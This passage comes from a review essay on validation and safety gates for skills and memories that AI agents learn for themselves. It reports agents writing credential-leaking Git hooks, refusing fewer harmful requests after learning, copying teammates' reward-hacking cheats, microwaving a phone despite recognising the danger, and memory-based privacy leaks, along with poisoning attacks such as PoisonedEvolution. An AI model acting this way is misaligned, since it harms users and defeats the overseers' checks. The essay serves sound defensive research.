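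Another weakness is that the test tasks are not held out, since they come from the same day's sessions that the model used to write the change. A new procedure for summarizing messages might pass on the tasks it was based on but still interfere with scheduling meetings, which the test might not include. The same model also wrote and judged the changes, so it could repeat its own mistakes when judging.

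Ma and colleagues say that performance is more stable when changes are validated than when they are deployed directly. But their six-day experiment has no run without validation, so it can't separate the effect of the gate from the effect of writing better skills. The nightly test probably stops some bad changes, but it doesn't guarantee that each day's skills will be at least as good as the previous day's.

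### FinSkillOps and the protected suite

FinSkillOps directly tests whether a new skill harms performance on other tasks. When the system makes the same kind of error several times, such as using figures from the wrong year, a language model drafts a skill to prevent it. The skill must increase the number of correct answers to target questions that involve that type of error. It must also preserve every correct answer in a protected suite, which in the main study had 90 questions the system had previously answered correctly and 30 high-risk ones. Finally, it must stay inactive on a set of questions outside its scope.

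Over 12 rounds, the system proposed 33 skills and promoted six. Five candidates failed the protected suite, with seven regressions in total. One of these, Table Row Lock, restricted the agent to a single table row, which prevented legitimate calculations across several rows. Another, which split questions into steps, improved the target answers but overcomplicated simple questions and misdirected the search for evidence. A gate that checked only the target questions might well have promoted it.

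A rejected skill could be revised and tested again. The first version of a skill for combining evidence reduced the target errors from eight to five but broke one protected answer. The second passed the protected suite but did not activate reliably. After the team improved the diagnosis of errors, a third version reduced the target errors to two with no protected regressions, and the system promoted it.

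On 200 monitoring questions, the share of answers that were not fully correct fell from 20.0% to 12.5%. The team had also changed how the system diagnosed errors and selected skills, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new skills alone.

Ma and colleagues removed the protected gate in a separate experiment with 114 difficult questions. Without it, each promoted skill raised the share of correct answers to its target questions by an average of 78 percentage points, compared with 62 points with the gate. But three protected answers got worse, and the overall score was 0.23 points lower on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.41). On two public question sets, the loss was about 0.1 points and both intervals included zero. Removing all the learned skills lowered the score on the difficult questions by 0.85 points, so the skills mattered more than the protected gate.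 Of the three systems, only this one was tested with part of its gate removed.

### The limits of a zero-regression rule

A rule that allows no losses can reject harmless skills by chance. Suppose the agent usually answers all 100 protected questions correctly, but has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong on any run. A skill with no effect would pass only 37% of the time. FinSkillOps runs its model at a setting that makes its answers more repeatable, so the problem is probably smaller there. A company whose agent gives more variable answers could repeat each failed question several times before counting it as a regression, provided it sets the number of repeats in advance.

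Passing the suite doesn't prove that a skill is harmless. A skill with no losses on 100 randomly chosen questions could still have a true loss rate as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The suite can also miss a skill that activates when it isn't needed. One promoted skill, which checked calculations against the cited figures, later activated on simple year-on-year comparisons that didn't need it. Monitoring during use revealed the problem, and the team narrowed the conditions for activation without changing the skill's text. It had also overridden another skill's instructions about units, so the team had to give one skill priority over the other.

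The design called for a financial expert to review high-risk or unclear candidates. No expert was available, so the system treated that step as passed, and the automatic checks decided every case. Quarantining those candidates by default would have been safer.

FinSkillOps also tests before removing a skill. When the skill for combining evidence took over the work of an older one, the system ran the protected suite without the older skill, found no regressions, and retired it. The library didn't keep growing under this gate. It had four active skills in every round from 5 to 12, and their combined text shrank from 421 to 347 tokens (words or pieces of words).

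### WikiSkill keeps the notes when a skill fails

WikiSkill separates the skills an agent follows from a wiki of notes that explain how those skills came about. After each round of training tasks, one model updates the wiki, then another reads it and proposes a change to one skill. If the change fails the gate, the system restores the previous skills but keeps the wiki, the rejected text and its score.

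In a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent kept picking up objects and putting them back. The first proposed skill, an instruction to act with its goal in mind, failed validation. With that failure on record, the next proposal was a more concrete rule, never to return an item to its original location, and it passed.

The agent that does the tasks normally cannot read the wiki, so a mistaken note can affect its behaviour only through a skill that has passed the gate. This restriction also helped performance, since the agent's final score across four benchmarks fell from 63.7% to 60.9% when Tang and colleagues let it read the wiki during training. A bad note can still lead to wasted proposals later, and the system has no automatic way to prune the wiki.

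Tang and colleagues tested WikiSkill with five models on five benchmarks. Average scores rose by 12 to 24 points, depending on the model. Each run normally allowed eight proposals, and the gate accepted two or three on average. Removing the wiki reduced the average score on four benchmarks from 63.7% to 48.7%, which is good evidence that the wiki helps. Tang and colleagues did not test WikiSkill without the gate, so the gate's own contribution is unknown.

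### Small validation sets and lucky scores

Some of WikiSkill's validation sets are very small. The one for web search has ten tasks, so a single extra correct answer raises the score by 10 points and is enough for promotion. Suppose a new skill is useless, and the agent has a 30% chance of solving each task with or without it. The skill would still have about a 40% chance of beating the agent's first score. That chance would be lower if the agent always solved some tasks and always failed others.

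Tang and colleagues acknowledge this noise. They ran the process three times and measured the final skills on 85 to 280 separate test tasks per benchmark, so the overall gains don't depend on lucky validation scores. But individual promotions can still be mistakes. The smallest model's score on long documents fell from 30.2% to 28.5% with skills that had passed its own gate, although a difference that small could be chance.

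The gate also compares each candidate with the incumbent's stored score instead of running the incumbent again. If luck raised that score, a better candidate may fail to beat it. In the household simulation, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved all 18 validation tasks without any skills. The process ended there because no candidate could score higher, yet the model solved only 85.9% of the test tasks. Qin and colleagues' gate avoids this by running both versions on fresh episodes, which takes twice as many runs.

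Another remedy is to count uncertainty against the change. El Hattami and colleagues choose the thresholds for changing a workflow from records of past changes. They allow a threshold only if an upper confidence bound on its rate of bad changes stays below a limit. At 95% confidence, no bad changes in five cases would give an upper bound of about 35%, while none in 50 would bring it down to 5%, so a short clean record isn't enough. The method can't guarantee safety on future websites, because the records come from old ones.

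### When the model or the skill library changes

Even a well-tested skill may suit only the model it was tested with, as with the experience memory in *REM*. Spreadsheet skills that WikiSkill developed with the small model Qwen-3.5-4B reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. The skills prescribed single-line commands, which helped the small model avoid errors but kept the stronger one from writing complete scripts. The gate tested these skills only with the small model, so it could not detect the drop in Gemini's score. Skills from a larger Qwen model raised Gemini's score to 63.4%.

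Later skills can also undo earlier ones. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that traded in real and simulated markets. An agent learned from two episodes of one kind of market, then from three of other kinds. The researchers then repeated the original test. Most methods lost less than an agent that saved nothing, but SkillOpt, a method that normally validates its changes, lost more. The worst losses were concentrated in a minority of runs, so an average over all runs could hide them.

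One possible reason is that not every update goes through the gate. When Ma and colleagues tried SkillOpt on financial questions, its main gate accepted no changes. A separate update at the end of each training cycle was set to skip validation, and accuracy fell from 68% to 67%. A drop of one question in 100 is not evidence of harm, but with this setting an agent can change even when its gate has approved nothing. Lin and colleagues do not establish whether updates that bypassed the gate caused the losses in their trading tests.

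A company could add a few tests to its protected suite whenever it promotes a skill, so that later candidates have to preserve what the skill achieved. This slows each decision, and the company has to revise the suite when a correct answer changes. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that better testing would be worth some of that extra time and work. The agents often produced candidates with large gains on held-out tasks, but the updates they selected consistently fell short of the best ones available.

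## Safety checks on skills learned from harmful tasks

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents learn skills that complete tasks by harmful means, and whether a safety check can keep such skills out of use.

The main example is a Git hook, a script that the version control program Git runs automatically at events such as a branch switch. A user asks a coding agent to write a hook that sends a project's local configuration files to a team address, and to save it as the standard convention. Such files often contain passwords and access keys. The agent complies, and its learning method turns the session into a skill. Many tasks later, someone in a new session asks only for the standard hooks in a fresh copy of a project. The agent finds the skill and writes a hook that sends the local files to an outside address, whereas without the skill it wrote hooks that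 sent nothing out.

Mao and colleagues call this failure "skill misevolution". The agent writes an unsafe procedure into a skill, then retrieves that skill for a later task, follows it and causes harm. The second user in the example did nothing wrong and received working hooks, so a test of usefulness would not have caught the problem.

Learning from ordinary tasks can also make an agent refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that a coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it learned from ordinary programming tasks, and 54.4% afterwards.

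### An experiment that keeps only the skills

Mao and colleagues wrote 525 tasks, arranged in 25 episodes of 21. Each episode has seven blocks of three tasks. The first, third and fifth blocks contain malicious tasks, and the second, fourth and sixth contain related but harmless ones. The learning method updates the skill library after each of these six blocks. The last block contains harmless tasks in a new session.

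Every task starts with an empty conversation on a clean system, and only the skill library carries over from one task to the next. Mao and colleagues checked beforehand that an agent without skills did the harmless tasks safely. So if the agent later causes harm during those tasks, the library is the likely cause.

The experiments covered four agents: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw. Each ran with five learning methods, and Hermes also ran with its own built-in method, for a total of 21 combinations. All used the same underlying model, MiniMax-M2.7.

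The experimental conditions make misevolution likely. An automated search looked for situations in which learning produced unsafe skills, and Mao and colleagues built the episodes around three that were confirmed. In one, the agent learns an unsafe procedure under an innocent label such as "monitoring", then follows it whenever a task mentions monitoring. Half of the learning tasks are malicious, and the agents completed 44% to 65% of those even without learning. The results are therefore good evidence that misevolution can happen, but they don't show how often it would happen in a company whose users rarely ask for anything harmful.

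### More useful and more harmful

All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills. In 19 of them, a task in the new session retrieved such a skill, and 15 caused harm there (14 according to a second AI judge). Learning raised the share of harmless tasks completed in 15 combinations and the share of malicious tasks completed in 17, compared with agents that learned nothing. Of the 15 combinations that caused harm in the new session, 12 were also more useful there than the same agent without learning, so a company that chose its learning method by usefulness alone could easily choose a dangerous one.

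The malicious tasks were the main source of the harm. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, the average share of new-session tasks with a harmful outcome fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Usefulness fell slightly, from 52.9% to 50.1%.

EvoSkill, one of the learning methods, can teach an agent to stop refusing because it learns from failures, and a refused malicious task counted as a failure in this experiment. With EvoSkill, Claude Code's completion rate on malicious tasks rose from 56% to 80%. EvoSkill also caused harm in 25% to 31% of new-session tasks on every agent. SkillOpt's validation score rewarded completing the harmful goal on malicious tasks, so its gate could have favoured harmful edits, but SkillOpt caused no harm in the new session on any agent.

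A few malicious tasks may be enough to raise the harm rate. In a further test of two combinations, the average harm rate in the new session was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. Mixing harmless and malicious tasks in the same update made little difference. The rise after the first three tasks is more credible than the exact rates, because Claude Code with the method AutoSkill had a harm rate of 34.7% in this test but 16.0% in the main experiment, under what appears to be the same schedule.

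### How SafeEvolve checks and repairs a skill

Mao and colleagues' remedy, SafeEvolve, can be added to an existing learning method. It works in this order:

1. The learning method proposes a candidate.
2. A critic, which is a language model, reads the candidate and the record of its origin, earlier versions and past results. It gives a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks any unsafe passages. Ordinary skills pass by default, and the critic ignores misuse that is merely conceivable.
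3. A deleter, also a language model, cuts the marked passages or narrows a rule that is too general. It may not add anything, even a request for confirmation.
4. The critic scores the repaired version, which replaces the candidate only if it still loads and its risk is lower. The deleter gets at most two attempts.
5. If no repair succeeds, the original candidate enters the library unchanged, with the critic's audit attached.
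6. When a later task needs a skill, SafeEvolve favours those with high usefulness and low risk. If the task causes harm, every skill it retrieved gets a mark against it. SafeEvolve retires a skill after two marks, or if its risk reaches 0.6.

Because of the fifth step, SafeEvolve is not a strict gate. It can soon retire a candidate with a very high risk score, but one that scores 0.5 can go into normal use even though the critic found a problem. That candidate may then have to cause harm twice before SafeEvolve retires it. This might be acceptable for a skill that slows down a web service, but not for one that leaks customer records.

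The deleter can only remove content, so it can't introduce new behaviour, but it can leave a skill useless. In Monday's deployment file, the critic would probably mark the administrator login and the skipped health check. The deleter could cut both, but could not add an instruction to wait longer for the check. The shortened file would load and have a lower risk score, so SafeEvolve would save it even if the skill could no longer deploy anything.

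A variant called SafeEvolve-UP tries to prevent this. Its deleter must preserve the harmless part of the workflow, and the repaired skill must pass a replay on a small set of harmless tasks. If the repaired skill fails, SafeEvolve-UP can quarantine the original skill. It also responds to harmful reuse in stages, first ranking the skill lower, then quarantining it, and finally retiring it.

### Usefulness checks and safety checks compared

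Mao and colleagues compared the mitigations on OpenClaw, using two learning methods, AutoSkill and EvoSkill. The usefulness-only check, an alternative to SafeEvolve, intervenes at the same points and has the same limit on library size. It considers only whether skills load and help with harmless tasks, and it can downgrade or retire skills but not repair them. The comparison also included two existing security tools: SecureClaw, which audits and hardens OpenClaw using fixed rules, and ClawKeeper, which adds safety skills, plugins and a separate program that monitors the agent.

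Each row of the table covers 150 task runs in the new session:

| Mitigation | Harmful outcome | Useful task completed | Unsafe skill retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% (32 runs) | 53.3% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness signals only | 8.0% (12 runs) | 72.0% | 30.7% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% (7 runs) | 60.0% | 24.7% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% (11 runs) | 59.3% | 25.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% (6 runs) | 40.7% | 8.7% |
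| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% (8 runs) | 52.0% | 11.3% |

Every mitigation clearly reduced harm, but the differences between them are small. SafeEvolve's 4.0% is six cases in 150 runs, compared with seven cases for SecureClaw and eight for SafeEvolve-UP. Even if the 150 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for SafeEvolve would be about 1.5% to 8.5%. They are not fully independent, because the three new-session tasks in each episode share a library.

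Errors by the AI judge could also change counts this small. In a sample of 450 runs that people had labelled, the judge wrongly flagged 12 as harmful and missed 18 harmful ones. That sample deliberately included borderline cases, so errors are probably less common in ordinary runs.

The usefulness-only check looks like a good compromise until the two learning methods are separated:

| Mitigation | Harm with AutoSkill | Harm with EvoSkill |
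|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Usefulness signals only | 16.0% | 0% |
| SecureClaw | 9.3% | 0% |
| ClawKeeper | 14.7% | 0% |
| SafeEvolve | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 8.0% | 2.7% |

With EvoSkill, the usefulness-only check eliminated the harm and raised usefulness from 40% to 64%, probably because many of the unsafe skills were also poor at harmless work. With AutoSkill, it raised usefulness from 66.7% to 80% but did not reduce harm. The check doesn't examine what a skill contains, so it can leave an unsafe step in a procedure that works.

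SafeEvolve had the lowest harm rate with AutoSkill, but each figure in this table comes from only 75 runs. The difference between its five harmful cases and the 11 with no mitigation could be partly luck. Retrieval of unsafe skills fell much more, which is stronger evidence that SafeEvolve works. An unsafe skill that one task retrieves without causing harm could still cause harm in a later task, so SafeEvolve may have an advantage that episodes of three tasks are too short to show.

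SafeEvolve greatly reduced usefulness, completing 19 fewer useful tasks than the agent with no mitigation. It probably still retained some of the benefit of learning, since OpenClaw without any skills completed only 24% of the tasks by the second judge's count. SafeEvolve-UP recovered most of the loss, but SecureClaw did slightly better than SafeEvolve-UP on both harm and usefulness. For a company that already runs a tool like SecureClaw, the main reason to add SafeEvolve is to keep unsafe skills out of later sessions.

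### The effect of removing each component

Mao and colleagues then removed parts of SafeEvolve one at a time:

| Version | Harmful outcome | Useful task completed | Unsafe skill retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.0% | 40.7% | 8.7% |
| Without the deleter | 7.3% | 44.7% | 8.0% |
| Without marks for harmful reuse | 4.0% | 32.0% | 6.7% |
| Without safety retirement | 5.3% | 60.7% | 17.3% |

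The deleter seems to matter mainly with AutoSkill, where the harm rate rose from 6.7% to 14.7% without it. With EvoSkill, harmful cases fell from one to none without it. The deleter had also made 29 recorded repairs with AutoSkill, compared with three with EvoSkill.

Removing the marks did not change harm in the new session, but it raised the harm rate on harmless tasks during learning from 4.4% to 8.2% (from 20 to 37 of 450 runs). This larger sample gives better evidence that tracking reuse helps.

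Retirement worked as designed, and none of the 169 skills that reached two marks came back into use. Without it, 144 of 150 did. But retirement also accounts for much of the lost usefulness. Without it, the agent completed 20 percentage points more of the useful tasks, with only two more harmful cases. One possible reason is that SafeEvolve marks every skill retrieved in a harmful run, so a good skill can be retired because of a bad one used alongside it. Quarantining marked skills until someone works out which one caused the harm might preserve more of the good ones.

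SafeEvolve also did little to stop the agent from carrying out malicious requests. OpenClaw completed 44.0% of the malicious tasks without learning and 70.4% with it. SafeEvolve lowered the rate with learning only to 66.0%, so the agent was still considerably more willing or able to do harm on request than before it learned.

### Harmless skills that help with harmful requests

This may be because even a harmless skill can make a harmful task easier. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with skills that contained no harmful goals or deliberately unsafe instructions. The tests used five models and three sets of tasks, covering online services, computer use and simulated housework. On average, the skills raised accuracy on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points, and raised the share of harmful requests on which the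 agent took an unsafe action by the same amount.

In one example, a user asked a household agent to microwave a mobile phone. The agent recognized the danger and refused when it had no skills, but when it was given general instructions for household tasks, it recognized the danger and switched the microwave on anyway. Skills written by experts had a similar effect, so the problem wasn't limited to procedures the agents had learned themselves.

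The effect was stronger when the skills were relevant. Agents given skills matched to the task took unsafe actions on 53.4% of harmful requests, compared with 43.4% for agents given randomly chosen skills and 39.1% for agents given unrelated text of the same length. A longer prompt alone therefore can't explain the increase.

Selecting skills for usefulness made unsafe behavior worse. Zhang and colleagues revised the skills over 100 steps, choosing revisions by how well they worked on harmless tasks. Accuracy on those tasks rose by another 9.6 points, but unsafe actions on harmful requests also rose by 4.9 points.

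A critic that reads only the skill can do little here, because the instructions for publishing a post are the same whether the post is honest or fraudulent. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a guard that checks each action against the user's request before the agent takes it. With one of the models, the guard reduced unsafe actions by 24 to 46 points, depending on the set of tasks. An agent with both skills and the guard was still more accurate than one with neither, but the gain was smaller than with skills alone. On the household tasks, the agent still acted unsafely on 44% of harmful requests. A company would need both kinds of check, because if the guard misses one action in a Git hook, the hook could leak files every time it runs.

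### Stricter gates before use

SafeEvolve admits candidates it cannot repair, whereas a stricter gate would keep them away from the agent. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests such a gate on command-line tasks. New skills start in storage that the agent cannot read. To pass the first test, a skill must have the right format, must not lower performance on 14 held-out tasks, and must pass a language model's review for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe operations. A second test then admits only skills that improve the agent when combined with the others.

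The gated agent finished 10 percentage points above the best result of an agent that saved everything. When Shang and colleagues removed the bad skills afterwards instead, the agent recovered only 17% of the performance it had lost, because it had already used those skills to write others. They measured performance, not harm, so the result doesn't prove that a strict gate would prevent leaks. But most successful SkillJack attacks also kept working after the records behind them were deleted. Chen and colleagues make a related criticism of SafeEvolve, that the experiments support its repair and retirement of individual skills but don't show that it removes everything derived from them.

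A gate can also check how many independent sources support a skill. Chen and colleagues describe PoisonedEvolution, an attack that plants a few sessions to make a harmful procedure look common and successful. In one setting, a gate that required evidence from varied sources blocked all 25 candidates that rested on a single group of sessions. Such a gate would also stop one user from making a leaking Git hook the standard for everyone, though several attackers working together could fake independent support.

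### Rejected work that other agents can still read

A gate may not stop a harmful skill from spreading if agents can still see what the gate rejected. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, and agents could pass that test only by breaking an explicit rule against cheating. 7% of agents working alone cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a teammate's cheat in the shared record also cheated.

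Reversing an earlier approval also had a limited effect. When the record labelled a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When a further line showed that an audit had reversed the decision, 68% still did. Even with the reversal, the record gave them a working method for passing the faulty test.

Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the conditions Vaid tested. The habit of cheating carried over only weakly through written notes. Among fresh agents given only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% when the agent that wrote the notes had seen an empty record.

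Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying. Until someone does, a company should probably keep rejected and quarantined skills where reviewers can read them but working agents cannot, as WikiSkill does with its notes on failed skills. When a repair fails, SafeEvolve instead leaves the unsafe passage in a skill the agent can retrieve and keeps the warning in a separate record.

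## Checking a growing memory, entry by entry and as a whole

An agent may save dozens of memories in a day, most of them a sentence or two long. A gate can review each proposed memory separately, as some agent products do when they ask the user to approve an entry, or it can test the agent with the whole memory store, with the new entries included. Reviewing entries separately takes less work and can stop false, copied or outdated memories, but it can't detect harm that occurs only when the agent reads several true memories together.

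### Five copies of one mistake

Suppose five sessions of a coding agent each propose the note "the orders service needs Python 3.9". The note looks well supported. But if all five sessions read it in the same old setup guide, the company has only one piece of evidence, and it may be out of date. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, describe GovMem, a gate for this problem. It reads the agents' session records and handles each proposed memory in four steps:

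1. It groups similar observations into one candidate and records where each came from, including the source, the prompt and any earlier event it depends on.
2. It estimates how much independent support the candidate has. Observations that share a prompt, a tool, an intermediate result or a parent event don't count as separate votes.
3. It looks for counterevidence and assigns a scope, such as the project, software version and environment in which the claim holds.
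4. It answers promote, reject or needs review.

For the Python note, the five sessions would count as one group. A session that ran the service on Python 3.12 would be counterevidence, unless the note applies only to an older branch of the code. If GovMem can't settle the question, it sends the note to a person.

### How many bad memories GovMem lets through

The false promotion rate is the share of promoted memories that the gate should have kept out. In synthetic tests, a rule that promoted claims based on how often they appeared had a rate of 0.597. GovMem reduced this to 0.040 while still promoting 96% of the good memories, and sent 15% of candidates to review. Counting distinct sources instead of repetitions didn't help (0.625), probably because different sources can still depend on the same prompt or event. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic tests favour GovMem because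 they contain the kinds of signals it looks for.

Qi and colleagues also tried several policies on 120 candidates from their own project's session records and reports, which people had labelled:

| Policy | Promoted | Sent to review | False promotion rate | Good memories promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 120 | 0 | 0.442 | 100% |
| Check source and scope | 105 | 5 | 0.371 | 98.5% |
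| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 45 | 0.097 | 97.0% |
| Review everything without independent support | 61 | 59 | 0.033 | 88.1% |
| GovMem | 31 | 83 | 0.032 | 44.8% |

GovMem made 31 promotions, and only one was wrong. But it sent 69.2% of the candidates to people and promoted fewer than half of the good memories by itself. On the 35 held-out candidates, its false promotion rate was 0.111, or one wrong promotion in nine. The interval for that rate is 0 to 0.375, so the true rate could be much higher.

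The fourth policy in the table is far simpler. It sends a person every candidate that lacks independent support, and checks the source and scope of the rest. It promoted almost twice as many good memories as GovMem, with nearly the same false promotion rate and fewer reviews. On this evidence, a company would do better with the simpler policy unless it needs GovMem's detailed records of sources and counterevidence.

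GovMem did much worse on outside data. Qi and colleagues had people review 133 high-impact candidates selected from recorded sessions of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The dependency-aware policy had promoted 72 of these candidates, and 11 had passed a stricter verification check. The reviewers found none safe to promote automatically. They rejected 114, including all 11 that had passed the stricter check, and left 19 for further review.

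The supposed verification in those 11 was mostly standard output from a testing program, warnings, file listings or the agent's own account of its debugging. A log that ends with "42 tests passed" looks like proof, but the tests may be unrelated to the claim in the memory.

The 133 candidates were a deliberately difficult selection, so the result doesn't mean that agents never write a safe memory. The two reviewers gave the same label in only 58.6% of cases. They mostly disagreed about whether to reject a candidate or review it further, and they never both considered the same candidate safe. Qi and colleagues prepared a test of whether false memories change an agent's later judgments but have not run it.

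### Comparing an entry with its source

A false memory can also come from a single session that the agent recorded wrongly. Zhang and Li (2026) propose *ConsistencyGate*, which asks a language model five times to rate how strongly the source supports a candidate memory, on a scale from 0 to 1. It admits the candidate if the average is at least 0.7. The check takes about a third of a second per fact.

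Zhang and Li tested the gate on real conversations in which they had planted false facts by changing one detail, such as the country someone had moved from. Half of the candidate facts were false, compared with 34.1% of those the gate admitted in one set of conversations and 36.7% in another. In the first set, the gate also rejected 42% of the correct facts. The test was fairly favorable to the gate, because the correct version of each fact was already in memory for comparison.

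Some false memories are harder to detect because each part appears in the source conversation. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, describe a conversation in which a woman hopes to start a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive social network. The memory system recorded that she was actively building the academy with her network's support. A reviewer who looks up "academy" and "supportive network" will find both in the conversation, although it never says that she has started or that anyone is helping.

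Liu and Zhao examined a sample of 391 memories written by two systems and found 78 that the earlier conversation did not support. A gate admitted between 59% and almost 90% of those 78, depending on the model and the method of checking.

When Liu and Zhao made the check stricter by asking the model Gemma to confirm four further details, all of them true, the share of valid memories it admitted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%. Checking only the passages that the memory system cites would also reject many valid memories. The cited passages did not sufficiently support almost half of the memories, but a wider search of the conversation found support for about 60% of these.

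### Two true entries and one leak

Suppose a gate checks every entry correctly, and the agent proposes these two in different weeks:

- "Customer 4417 is Northfield Clinic." The agent learned this during a billing task.
- "Customer 4417 wants its upgrade postponed until the data breach inquiry ends." This came from a scheduling task.

Both are true, useful and well supported. The first contains nothing secret, since the clinic is listed on the company's website, and the second names nobody. An entry-level gate would probably promote both. Then another customer asks why the upgrade schedule has changed, and the agent drafts a reply:

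| Memories in the store | What the reply might reveal |
|---|---|
| Neither | Some dates have moved |
| First only | Some dates have moved |
| Second only | An unnamed customer asked for a delay during an inquiry |
| Both | Northfield Clinic is under inquiry for a data breach |

To find the leak, the gate has to run this request with both memories in the store. If it tests each candidate with the existing store, it will reject whichever arrives second, even if the first would be easier to do without. It could instead restrict one of the memories, for example by letting only billing sessions read the customer's name.

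*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies compositional privacy leakage, in which several agents each disclose a harmless piece of information and the pieces together reveal something private. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 288 invented histories in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* to show that this can also happen with a single agent's memory. In one example, the user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A public directory in a third session lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. When the user later asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list for the appointment, the agent's memory contains enough to infer that the appointment is for counselling.

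With six different memory systems, the agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, disclosed the complete secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of the histories, although the task never required it. It did so in 22.9% when given the full conversations, and never when given no history. Across all the models tested, the rates with retrieved memories ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%. Every history contained a secret, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

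Yang and colleagues then replaced names and identifiers that appeared in several records, to make it harder to tell that the records concerned the same person. Across 207 histories in which the service, place and date all remained visible, disclosures fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. In the Northfield example, "4417" links the entries and makes the leak possible. When a gate reviews the first entry, there is no way to tell that a later one will use the same number.

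### Why a rising count of violations can mislead

A rising total of violations doesn't by itself show that a growing memory makes an agent less safe. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) counted an agent's unsafe replies in a test using a mailbox from the energy company Enron, with 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001. The total rose steadily as the agent's memory grew, but so did the total for an agent with no memory.

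Part of the reason is that a running total can never fall. As Enron approached collapse, the volume of email also surged and the subjects became more sensitive, so both agents had more chances to make a serious mistake. The agent with memory had more violations than the other, but the graph couldn't show how much of the rise came from its memory.

To separate the two effects, Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept the test requests the same and changed only the memory:

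1. They reset the agent and replayed the first 200 interactions, so that its memory contained what it would have saved by then.
2. They froze this memory as a read-only snapshot, which the test requests could not alter.
3. They ran 40 fixed requests, called probes, with the snapshot.
4. They ran the same probes on the same model without memory.
5. They repeated the process with the first 400 interactions, then 600, and so on.

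A probe counted as a memory-induced violation only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. The violation rate is the share of probes that met all three conditions.

In one case, a company's agent processed two emails about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. The summary in its memory gave them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

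### Violation rates by memory design

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two invented streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one set in a medical practice and the other in a university registrar's office. On the invented streams, designs that searched the whole history for related material reached violation rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. With a short-term memory, which returns only the latest items, the rate usually stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 however long the agent had been in use. Rates were lower on the Enron emails, but the trend and the ranking of the designs were similar.

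Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute the differences to how widely a design searches and how much it summarizes. The evidence for searching is stronger. Long-Term Memory, one of the designs with a large increase, retrieves only original text, so summaries can't explain its result.

The order of the interactions mattered less than their content. Violations still rose when Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the stream in blocks of 50, and for most designs they rose even when every interaction was shuffled. The main exception was MemTree, which stores memories in a branching structure and had a much lower violation rate after the full shuffle. For most designs, then, testing the current store should reveal most of the risk, regardless of the order in which entries arrived.

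These rates are poor forecasts for ordinary use because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose probes that at least one design had failed in a trial run. A random set of requests showed the same trend at lower rates. The AI judge also raised many false alarms. In an audit, a human reviewer agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge attributed to memory.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise every rate equally and can't create a trend. That is plausible but uncertain, because the judge wrongly flagged 112 answers given with memory and only 35 given without it. The judge might also make more mistakes as the agent retrieves more. The Enron results are more convincing. The judge wrongly flagged only two of the 186 memory-based Enron answers audited, and the violation rate still rose.

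### Harmless notes around an unsafe one

Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran a different test on agents that can use a computer's files and command line. Each of 20 probes included a workflow note that the agent itself had saved, such as one for a health-check script that exposes passwords. They then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer conversations to the memory. They put unique strings in the credential files so that a text search could detect any exposure without an AI judge.

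In all seven combinations of model and platform, exposures became more frequent as the memory grew. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 reached a rate of 0.10 on the platform OpenClaw and 0.30 on a similar one, SecLaw. With 20 probes, the difference is only four cases. Newer models may behave differently. None of the agents flagged the unsafe behaviour.

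The results may have occurred because a long memory draws the model's attention away from its safety instructions, or because routine talk of configuration files makes handling credentials seem normal. Either way, checking the added conversations one by one at the gate would reveal no reason to reject any of them. A safety check on saved skills might catch the workflow note itself.

### Checks at the moment of use

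A memory can cause one of these violations only after the agent retrieves it, so a system can also check retrieved memories before the agent answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved memories. It also considers the memories' age and how closely they match the request. If it predicts a violation, the system can remove the suspect memories, answer without any memory or ask for verification.

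The monitor caught 97.0% of violations in the medical stream and 98.4% in the registrar stream, but the published scores imply that only about 54% and 40% of its alarms, respectively, were correct. False alarms may be tolerable if they only lead the agent to give a less personal answer, but they would take up a lot of people's time if someone had to review each one. The AI judge also helped decide which answers counted as violations, so some of the violations the monitor caught may not have been real.

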